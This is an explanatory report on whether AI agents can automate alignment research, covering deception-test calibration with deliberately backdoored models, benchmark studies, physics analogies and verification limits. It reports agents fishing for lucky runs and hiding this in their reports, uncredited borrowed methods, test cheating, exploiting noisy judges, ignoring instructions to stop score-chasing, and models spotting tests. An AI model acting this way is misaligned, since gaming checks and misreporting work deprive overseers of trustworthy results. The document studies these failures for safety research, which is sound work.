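AI agents can now run machine learning experiments with almost no help. But in two tests of open-ended research in 2026, they gave up on ideas after weak experiments or claimed more than their data supported. The newest models are much better at noticing when an instrument is giving wrong results. Noticing this is harder in alignment research, where the correct result may be unknown.

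### What experimental judgment consists of

*SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark built around real laboratory work, treats judgment as a series of decisions: what to analyse, whether to trust the data, which assumptions are sensible and what conclusions the evidence allows. The deception project needs all of these, as well as a test that could prove its claims wrong.

Suppose the team suspects that the model lies about finished work because its instructions seem to forbid giving up. Counting lies can't test this, because a high count would fit several other explanations. A better experiment would compare runs with the original instructions to runs with an added sentence saying that giving up is fine. If the explanation is right, the model should lie less often with the added sentence, and if it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong. Because any extra sentence might change the model's behaviour,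 the experiment also needs a control, which is a third set of runs with an equally long sentence about something else.

Now suppose the number of recorded lies falls to zero. The team counts a lie only when the log shows a failed test and the model's final message says the test passed. If the new sentence made the model stop before running any tests, the count would be zero even if the final messages were dishonest. Someone has to notice this before reporting that the problem is solved. Even without this flaw, the result would cover only one model and one kind of task.

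Agents easily produce plans that look reasonable but would not answer the research question. *SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark of research judgment, warns that carrying out such a plan can waste weeks.

### A detector that nobody could check

In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detector was an aluminium cylinder weighing more than a tonne, with sensors glued to its surface. A passing wave should make the cylinder ring very faintly, but heat and other disturbances do that too. Weber therefore ran a second cylinder about 1,000 kilometres away and looked for moments when both rang at once. He reported many, and they implied far more energy than most physicists thought possible. Other groups built detectors and found nothing.

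Harry Collins, who had studied the laser builders, interviewed the physicists and found that they disagreed about whose experiments were any good. He called their problem the experimenter's regress. To test a detector, they had to check that it gave the right answer, which depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth. But they needed a working detector to find that out.

By the mid-1970s nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Collins argued that the experiments alone could not have settled the question, and that physicists settled it partly by deciding whom to believe.

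Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied in the 1990s that Weber's critics had good reasons. They had calibrated their detectors by sending in pulses of known energy, and their way of analysing the data picked up those pulses better than Weber's did. When they tried his method on their own data, they still found no waves. Weber had also made mistakes that anyone could check. He once reported simultaneous signals in his own data and another group's, but he had misread the clock times and the recordings were more than four hours apart, so the match his analysis found could not have been real.

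Collins answered that calibration assumes the artificial pulse resembles a real wave. Weber disputed that assumption and said his method was better suited to real waves. Logically, Collins has a point, since no single check could have compelled Weber to give in. But Franklin's checks did not all depend on the same assumption, and the clock error, for example, counted against Weber whatever real waves look like.

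### Calibrating a test for deception

A test for deception has the same problem as Weber's cylinder. If a model passes, it may be honest, the test may be too crude, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. If it fails, it may be deceptive or the tasks may have confused it. To choose between these explanations, researchers would already have to know whether the model deceives people.

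Researchers can still calibrate the test on a model whose answer they know. They deliberately train the model to lie in certain situations, then check whether the test catches it. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to do this in 2023. These models serve the same purpose as the physicists' artificial pulses, and honest models show how often the test raises a false alarm.

Anthropic ran a blind version, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO used a similar method in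 2010, when a few insiders secretly added a fake signal and their colleagues analysed it for months before learning that it was fake.

Weber's objection applies here too, because a model that people have trained to lie may be easier to catch than one that started lying by itself. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is deceptive. Their test catches 80% of the deceptive models they have built and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If the new model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to

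(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%

But if the test would catch only 30% of naturally deceptive models, a model that passes still has about a 16% chance of being deceptive. We can't tell from the calibration which figure is right. Anthropic researchers gave a similar warning in 2024, after a simple detector almost perfectly predicted when some deliberately corrupted models would misbehave. They cautioned that the training might have made the bad behaviour unusually easy to detect.

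Independent checks help for the same reason they helped Franklin's case. In August, Chen and colleagues measured deception with public benchmarks, then with a hidden benchmark and simulated conversations. A flaw in one of these measures would not necessarily affect the others. But the measures are only partly independent, because a model that could recognise tests in general might behave well in all of them.

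### A simulator with a hidden fault

In November, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested in *SciResearch-Eval* whether agents notice a faulty instrument. They asked agents to measure how a material conducts and stores heat. An agent could heat a sample in up to four experiments of its own design and fit a simulator to the temperatures. For each property, it had to give a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. In some tasks the simulator lacked part of the physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. The sample was a more detailed simulation, so the researchers knew the right answers.

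When the simulator left out some of the physics, the ranges given by Claude Fable 5.2 contained the true value 99% of the time and those given by GPT-6 Astra 94% of the time, compared with between 20% and 62% for the other seven models. In one case, the sample conducted heat better as it got hotter, but the simulator assumed that temperature had no effect on conductivity. Claude Opus 5.5 heated the sample strongly in every experiment and put the conductivity between 0.80 and 1.75, missing the true value of 0.70. Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating, where the flaw hardly mattered, and put it between 0.68 and 0.72.

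Astra found conditions where the instrument could be trusted, as Franklin would recommend. It could do this without fully understanding the fault. Its ranges contained the truth 82% of the time even when it did not name the missing physics, compared with 77% for Opus 5.5 when it did.

A correct prediction did not guarantee correct figures for the material either. The agents also had to predict a measurement they could not make. In every task with missing physics, the current Claude models got this right within their stated range, even when their figures for the material were wrong. Someone who checked only the predictions would have wrongly trusted the simulator.

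Advising three of the weaker models to widen their ranges changed nothing. When Weston and colleagues told them Astra's strategy instead, their estimates moved closer to the truth, but their ranges also narrowed and contained it barely more often. At a higher reasoning setting, Opus 5.5's ranges contained the truth 97% of the time instead of 62%, though it wrote about 13 times as much. The researchers also tried higher settings on some older models and some with downloadable weights, but detected no improvement.

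These agents had a clue that the simulator was wrong, because its errors formed a pattern, sometimes many times larger than the noise in the thermometers. Alignment researchers may lack such a clue, since a deception test may show no sign of deception when the model recognizes it as a test.

### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much less defined problems. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public, so agents could not look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days on each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs and separate credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what it wrote.

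One question, which is close to alignment, is whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. The other is how to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data have changed enough to make the predictions worse.

The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

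For the personality paper, the agent picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without giving a principled reason. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured success partly by counting words typical of that trait, which is nearly circular. It also left out an obvious control, a model trained on ordinary instructions. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, had been pessimistic about this kind of work in his forecast for automated alignment research.

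For the alarm, the agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model. None worked, and it concluded that no signal of that kind would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a rule by giving an example. The agent offered another alarm that didn't use the model's internals, but that alarm's score fell from 0.76 on artificially altered data to 0.60 on real changes (0.5 is no better than guessing).

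Both failures began early. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried another, although it had 110 hours left. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were disappointing. An experiment too weak to detect an effect will come out negative whether or not the effect exists, so this procedure tends to eliminate the best ideas first.

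AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws while the agents still had time to fix them. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running better experiments, though each finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

The study is limited to two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, and the original authors had taken months. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But the main complaints were about specific choices, which more time would not obviously have fixed.

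A rerun of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, had most of the same faults. Sol did find a real dataset to test on. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, so it had little left to test the one it chose properly.

### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave agents a goal they could measure. The agents had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Their techniques were compared with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen SDPO, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

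On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from tricks outside the task. Adjusting for both, Owen and Bye reduced the figure to 15%, which Sol seemed to have achieved by copying existing methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The agents' own accounts were more favorable. When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out. Both agents described their mechanisms at length, though these had very little effect, and hardly acknowledged the earlier work they relied on.

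The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, but did not mention where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original. Since they should not have needed to invent the method, they probably lacked the skill or persistence to get a known idea working. The Glasgow physicists were in a similar position for years, but had the advantage of believing that Moscow's result was real.

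This is one method and a handful of runs, so 15% is a rough figure. It also says little about the models released since.

### Good habits without instructions

Agents do have some of the habits that were missing in these tests. In April's development runs, Anthropic's agents often ran a small test of an assumption before committing to full training. Wen and colleagues also report that the agents usually ran extensive ablations, removing one part of a method at a time to see whether it mattered. This kept their methods fairly simple. Scores kept rising late in the search, while the methods hardly became more complicated.

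Some agents also correct themselves. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which agents shared their studies on a common server. In the project's first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. Among Kirgis's agents, a lead agent caught all five cases in which its helpers had invented or misreported results. Another, after a critical AI review, ran a fair comparison with a rival method that overturned its own main claim.

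Feedback seems to explain most of the difference from the failures. The April agents got a score from a server within hours showing whether a change had helped, so ablations gave clear results and a quick test could save days. Kirgis's agents had no such score. They had to judge whether a dataset was varied enough or a negative result strong enough, which a quick experiment could not settle.

### Which faults will fade?

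Models will probably fail to notice faulty instruments less often as they improve. Fable 5.2 and Astra mostly avoided this mistake, and Opus 5.5 could too when it reasoned for longer. In a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, the AI company Prime Intellect found large differences in which experiments models chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest. Agents are already fairly reliable at routine monitoring. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks, according to Udinmwen.

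AI agents may also get better at learning from failure. Kirgis and colleagues supported their findings with a board game at which leading models did not improve even after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models have since improved substantially over ten games, the first models to do so. But a board game has a score, so this is only weak evidence that these models would know when to abandon a research direction.

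Overstated results are different because they can benefit the agent. In Epoch's test, Sol was trying to raise a score, and it repeated runs without disclosing them. When Kirgis had it write a paper, it registered its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result. The tasks differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that Sol fished for lucky runs because of how Epoch measured success, not because it didn't know good practice. Anthropic's agents also looked for lucky runs when doing so could raise their score.

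Greater capability may not fix this. Astra, the stronger model, still presented a borrowed method without crediting it. Even the caveats in Kirgis's papers may have been there to satisfy a reviewer, since weakening a claim until a reviewer can't object is easier than running the missing experiment. Some of the study's collaborators thought the early retreat to negative results resembled reward hacking.

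Scoring can also encourage honesty. Weston and colleagues used a rule under which an agent does best by stating the range it actually believes. They added the width of each range to 40 times the distance by which it missed the true value, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores were better. When the true value was 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scored 0.025, a vague range of 0.35 to 1.40 scored 0.60, and a confident but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scored 8.66.

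The rule needs a known answer, which alignment research rarely has. Models deliberately trained to misbehave could provide some known answers. Developers could have agents investigate many such models, mixed with honest ones, and score how well the agents' stated confidence matched the truth. Agents might then learn to report doubt when they have it, though the flaws they learned from would be ones that people had thought to plant.

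## How can the results of automated alignment research be checked?

Even if agents report their doubts honestly, someone has to check their work. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but not most alignment results, because the hard part is establishing what a result means. Many studies can misinterpret their results in the same way. Large physics collaborations have several defences against shared mistakes, and developers could copy most of them, though independent confirmation would be the hardest to arrange.

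### Where a computer can do the checking

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. The agents proved that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages.

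Nobody had to read those messages to know that the proof was right. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from definitions and axioms by fixed rules, and a program checks each step. The check doesn't depend on whether the author is trustworthy or the proof is readable. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had a Lean-checked proof of a related result by late August, though he called the first version he received from an AI model "the most horrendous I have ever read".

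Until recently, this kind of checking took too much labour for most research. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that translating the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, assuming 40 hours for a page of an undergraduate textbook and 20 times as much for a page of research. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, AI did years of human work in a weekend.

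People still have one job, which is to make sure the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but in alignment the equivalent job is most of the work. Lean could check a theorem about a training method, but to prove that a model doesn't deceive its users, someone would first have to define deception in mathematical terms that cover everything the model might say and do.

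### Why fast experiments are not enough

Ding and colleagues rank ways to check research done by AI agents. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by tests that run code and then by physical experiments. Human judgment and evaluations by other AI models are near the bottom. Nine of the systems they examined could run the whole research cycle without a person. Only one of them had an externally validated check built into that cycle, and that system predates language-model agents.

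Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar gap across science, with agents producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them, partly because growing cells and running chemical reactions take time. It treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions because researchers there can test ideas on a computer.

Alignment experiments run on computers too, and an agent can find out within hours whether a new training method lowers a deception score. It takes much longer to find out whether a lower score means less deception, and repeating the experiment doesn't help. A debate about automating alignment raised a similar problem from neuroscience. Researchers have tried to measure how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use as signals. One method gives about 1 millisecond and another about 10. Both results are repeatable, but the first method apparently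 measures how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between two cells. Someone had to question what the experiment was measuring to discover this.

Researchers also can't safely run the most direct test of alignment, which is to release a model and see whether it does harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, compares this to testing drugs. Testing a new drug on patients is informative but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may be misleading. Developers who want a model to make money can test it gradually, first with an imaginary trading account, then with a real one, and then with a whole company. Most failures along the way would lose only money, whereas a single failed test of a superintelligent model could be a catastrophe.

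The note concludes that alignment research could fall behind capabilities research for this reason, even if the alignment problem has a solution. Much depends on whether researchers can find tests that are both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. This should be easier if AI improves gradually, because the failures of today's models are then a better guide to how the next models will fail.

### How a false verdict could survive review

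Bowkis and colleagues make this problem part of a longer argument. In the programme they imagine, each generation of agents helps to show that the next one isn't scheming, and the new generation then joins the research. They argue that this process could end with people confidently releasing a dangerous model. The argument has six main premises:

1. Judging whether a model is safe involves fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic mistakes. One is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately corrupted model says about an ordinary one.
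2. Researchers have to rely on proxies for alignment. At present people design most of the proxies. If agents take over this job, a flaw in one of their measures will affect all the later research that tries to improve the score.
3. Training rewards agents for research that human judges approve of. It removes the mistakes that judges notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest.
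4. Agents also make mistakes that people would not make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, models can sometimes tell from subtle clues who wrote a text. A test written by an agent might therefore reveal to the model under study that it is a test, through a clue that no human reviewer would notice.
5. Errors in different studies are correlated. Agents share training, human reviewers share biases, and papers share methods and assumptions. The more papers there are, the harder it is to trace these connections.
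6. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. In alignment, the mistake may come to light only after people have released a dangerous model.

If all this is true, the overall verdict could be badly wrong even though every study passed review. This would be worse than failing to find a solution, because developers would not know that they had failed. Agents might also sabotage research deliberately, but the verdict could be wrong even if they don't.

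There is good evidence for the premise that agents try to look successful. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks. But people caught those attempts, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss. The evidence for the premise that agents make mistakes people wouldn't think of is weaker and comes largely from hypothetical examples.

Whether the sixth premise holds depends on the kind of failure a model causes. Developers already learn from the misbehaviour of released models and correct it in later ones. They lose this opportunity if a single failure is catastrophic, or if a model hides its misbehaviour so well that nobody notices. The argument therefore applies mainly to models much more capable than those researchers can study now. Bowkis and colleagues present the outcome they describe as possible and don't claim to know how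 likely it is.

### Ten reassuring papers

A numerical example illustrates the premise about correlated errors. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and agents write ten papers on the question. If the model is safe, every paper will be reassuring. If it is scheming, each paper still has a 50% chance of being reassuring.

All ten turn out to be reassuring. If the papers are independent, a scheming model would produce this result only once in 1,024 times, so the chance that the model is scheming falls to

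(0.2 × 0.5¹⁰) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every paper reassuring regardless. A scheming model would then get ten reassuring papers with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.101. The chance that the model is scheming becomes

(0.2 × 0.101) ÷ (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%

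This is about 100 times higher, although no individual paper has changed. Writing more papers barely helps if they all rely on the same theory:

| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance of scheming after 10 reassuring papers | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% | 11% |

Varying the assumptions helps more. If five papers rely on one theory and five on another, and each theory independently has a 10% chance of such a flaw, the chance of scheming after ten reassuring papers is about 0.4%.

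The verdict now depends mostly on how likely the papers are to share a flaw, which nobody knows in practice. Some connections between papers are easy to spot, such as when two use the same technique for examining a model's internals. Others may appear suddenly. For instance, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

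Developers could base the verdict on a few key papers so that there are fewer connections to trace. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent selects the papers, people have to trust its judgment about which ones matter.

### How physicists guard against shared mistakes

Large physics collaborations face a similar risk, because thousands of people use the same equipment and hope for the same discovery. Physicists who expect a particular answer may look hard for mistakes until they get it and then stop looking. One precaution is blind analysis, which means fixing the methods before looking at the data. In 2012, the team running CMS, one of the two detectors that found the Higgs boson, did this for new data in the range where the particle might appear, so that nobody could adjust the methods afterward to make a signal look stronger.

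Another precaution is to plant a false discovery. In 2010, LIGO secretly planted a fake signal, and the people who analysed it had a paper ready by the time they learned in March 2011 that it was fake. The exercise tested the whole process, from the detectors and software to the discussions about whether the evidence was strong enough to publish. In a similar test in 2007, physicists noticed a planted signal but decided it was too weak to announce as a discovery.

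Collaborations also review results internally before submitting them to a journal. At ATLAS, a small board of members who didn't carry out the analysis examines it in detail. The rest of the collaboration can then comment on the draft. Since nearly everyone's name will be on the paper, many people have a reason to object if something looks wrong.

The strongest protection against error was to build two detectors. ATLAS and CMS have different magnets and instruments, and separate teams run them. A faulty cable or software bug in one is unlikely to produce the same false particle in the other. In July 2012, both teams announced a new particle with about the same mass.

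Even two detectors can show the same false signal. In December 2015, both teams reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at the same energy, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what new particle might explain them. The excess disappeared when more data came in the following year. Both teams had searched in many places, and chance had produced a weak signal in each team's data. The detectors also share an accelerator and some of the theory and software used to interpret the data, so their results are not completely independent.

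### Which of these checks would work with agents?

Blind analysis may be easier with agents than with people, because developers control what an agent can see. In the deception project, an agent could write its scoring rules and analysis code without knowing which transcripts came from runs where the instructions allowed the model to give up. The August agents already had to describe each method before seeing its results. But a model that can recognise who wrote a text might guess what the developers have hidden. Blinding also wouldn't fix a bad definition of deception, since the agent would apply it equally to every transcript.

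Developers can also plant errors to test reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide mistakes in a set of papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. This would show how often reviewers miss a known kind of mistake, which is more useful than knowing how confident they feel. As with LIGO, the test works best if reviewers don't know when it's happening. It can't measure how often they miss kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought to plant.

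Internal review is easy to scale up, since a developer can assign a hundred agents to one paper. But if they all run on the same model as the author, they may miss the same flaws it does. Reviewers also need the power to require changes. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers correctly identified many flaws, and the agents responded by softening their claims. An agent should have to run any experiment that reviewers find missing before its result counts as evidence.

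Independent confirmation is the hardest check to reproduce in automated research. The closest equivalent to the ATLAS and CMS detectors would be two models from different companies, but these are trained on much of the same text and tend to produce similar ideas. Agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between the two detectors.

Using different methods may help more than using different models. One group could study the suspect model's outputs, another its internal workings and a third its training data. The groups would also have to finish before seeing each other's results. But agents that share findings can build on each other's ideas, as they did in April. Developers might therefore let agents share freely while looking for a method, then have separate groups test the result.

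### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

To check the results, people have to understand what the agents did. The AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact published three case studies in August 2026 that suggest this is already difficult. In each, a group of four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings. The agents could read each other's submissions, and a leaderboard showed each submission's score on a hidden test.

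Arcadia's researchers tried to judge the runs by their scores, by asking the people in charge and by analysing transcripts. The most useful method was what they call a check-in. They copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what it was working on, while the original agent carried on without seeing the question. Another model then rated how closely the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted.

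In the first study, the agents tried to train a model to associate unrelated concepts, such as the colour red, dogs and triangles, so that it could fill in any that were missing. The score rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well, but the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. Another had started optimising directly for the hidden test. A third had concluded that the test was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, so that one might score well by chance. These tricks didn't spoil the run, but the researcher had missed them.

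The second study was the most successful, apparently because of a mistake in the scoring. The agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive further training. The scoring was so easy that they reached the top score almost at once. They then devised harder tests and used them to build better backdoors. When the researchers repeated the run, the agents did much the same. Arcadia interprets this to mean that the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task once they could no longer raise their score.

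But the agents' reports became harder and harder to understand. One submission's title included the phrase "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". The agents had developed a private shorthand during the run, so a reader who had not followed it from the start could hardly tell what they had found. Arcadia's researchers saw this in all their runs.

In the third study, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions from talking to it. An AI judge scored the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and were resubmitting the same text, hoping for a higher score. The researchers told them to do good science instead, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score.

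A rerun with a different model went similarly, and the researcher dismissed it entirely. This time the check-ins revealed good work that the researcher had missed. After restarting with an empty memory, one agent stopped trying to raise its score and began analysing posts from a forum for alignment researchers. It went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

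This evidence comes from three projects at one organisation. The blog post was also an unusual task because the researchers had fixed its conclusion in advance, which may have led the agents to think that honesty didn't matter much. Check-ins depend on agents answering truthfully, and Arcadia warns against relying on them too heavily. Still, the human researchers misjudged two of the runs in opposite directions, which suggests that quick human impressions are a poor check.

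One suggestion for making such runs easier to follow is to have an agent submit written instructions instead of a finished solution. A second agent that knows nothing about the run would carry out the instructions, and the first agent's score would depend on the second agent's result. This would give the first agent a reason to write clearly, and a person could read the same instructions. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar method in which an agent condenses a large collection of papers into a few new results. Its score would depend on how well another agent could predict the collection's conclusions from those results.

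### Judging the work and judging how it was made

Arcadia's check-ins examined how the agents were working, while the leaderboard measured only what they submitted. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that most evaluation combines these two approaches. For example, someone who wants to know whether a physics textbook is accurate can check its claims, or find out who wrote it and how experts reviewed it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent one so consistent, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

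A proof can be checked in Lean without knowing anything about its author. Reviewers of human research usually rely on the assumption that the author was trying to get the right answer. That assumption is less safe with AI agents, so people need either stronger checks of the work or better evidence about how the agents behave.

People can use AI to help them judge work that would be too difficult for them to judge alone, an approach called scalable oversight. They might split a difficult question into easier ones, or have two models argue opposite sides while a person decides which is right. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how far this can go. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with such debates. But the immediate goal is to judge research of the quality that the best human experts produce, which should be easier than judging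 superhuman work.

Bowkis and colleagues see a more specific problem, which is that current methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to combine the many interdependent probabilities behind a verdict on safety. Debate works well when a conclusion follows from a chain of steps, because finding one bad step is enough to reject the conclusion, but a verdict on safety doesn't have that structure. Experts will also disagree on some of the smaller questions that are matters of judgment.

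Researchers can get better evidence about the agents by studying how their behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. For example, if people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, researchers can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on the third. This is weaker evidence than checking the answers, and it fails if the model detects that nobody can check its work and behaves differently. Tools that reveal what a model is trying to do could partly make up for these weaknesses, if researchers can make them reliable enough.

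### Why Carlsmith and Leike are more hopeful

Carlsmith accepts that alignment research is hard to evaluate, but he thinks the difficulty varies widely. Projects that try to improve a number are the easiest to evaluate. Work that resembles ordinary experimental science is harder, but researchers can still test an interpretation by making new predictions. He thinks much alignment research is of this kind, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it because scientists have a good record of evaluating such work. He worries more about research that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy.

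His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve methods for evaluating the rest of the research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the model's help. If they succeeded, the method they used to judge its suggestions might also work on questions nobody has answered. Researchers could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see which methods helped people find them.

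A critic of the essay replied that experiments can't show whether an agent has overlooked something. A person can usually confirm a gap that the agent points out in an analysis, but has nothing specific to check when the agent reports that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that the same difficulty would arise in automating other sciences and AI capabilities research, so companies would have strong commercial reasons to work on it. That is a reason to expect progress, but a company can accept more undetected mistakes in a product than in a judgment about whether a model is dangerous.

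Leike is more optimistic still. He expects researchers to understand the work of an agent about as good as they are, because alignment research is their own field. He also points out that researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong supervision. Where no good measure exists, they could write a detailed marking scheme, let agents try to exploit it, and then revise it until it is difficult to exploit. They could also have agents replicate the most interesting results many times.

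Arcadia's runs cast doubt on the first of these expectations. The supervisors understood the topics but still lost track of the agents' work, because the agents produced so much of it and wrote so unclearly. Developers can probably fix the writing, but the volume will grow as agents get faster. Replication also catches only some errors. It would expose a lucky training run, but a hundred replications by the same model could all repeat a mistaken assumption.

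Leike has responded to the worry about correlated errors by saying that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time. If they notice that agents keep making the same mistake, they can change the agents' instructions. He also thinks that most of the small judgments in a research project don't matter much. His response is plausible for mistakes that people can recognise once they see them, but Bowkis and colleagues are worried about mistakes that reviewers would miss even after looking.

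Leike acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it focused its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. He also accepts that many current methods will work less well once people can no longer understand what models are doing. Developers would then, he says, be trying to raise a score on a test they could neither inspect nor completely trust. He hopes that by then people will have built an automated researcher they have good reason to trust with the problem.

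## How much faster would alignment research go if some parts stayed human?

As long as people have to choose the questions and decide whether to believe the answers, the time they take limits how much agents can speed up alignment research. If those jobs take a fifth of a project's time, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if agents do everything else instantly. Estimates of how much AI has sped up AI research at the leading companies range from no significant acceleration to about a doubling, and none covers alignment research alone.

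### The speed-up formula

Let *p* be the share of a project's time that agents take over, and let *s* be how many times faster they do that work. The rest takes as long as before, so the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 argument about running one program on many processors. Suppose the deception project would take people ten weeks, six of them spent writing code, running tests and sorting logs. If agents do that part 20 times faster, it takes 0.3 weeks and the whole project takes 4.3 weeks, about 2.3 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would save only another one and a half working days.

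| Share of the time that agents take over | Agents 20 times faster | Infinitely fast agents |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 17 | 100 |

In 2023 Leike expected machines to end up doing 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. Automating 99% of the tasks may speed up research less than a hundredfold, because the formula is based on how long tasks take rather than how many there are, and the last 1% may include the slowest decisions.

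Agents also create work that the formula leaves out. If people need an extra week to check the agents' results, the project takes 5.3 weeks and the speed-up falls to 1.9. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Unless people relied on summaries, the research could go no faster than they could read.

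*Automation collapse* argues that some of the human work won't shrink at all. If people accept an agent's alignment method because it passes empirical tests, they still have to establish that the tests are good enough, which takes about as much work as it would for a method they had written themselves.

### Replacing judgment with experiments

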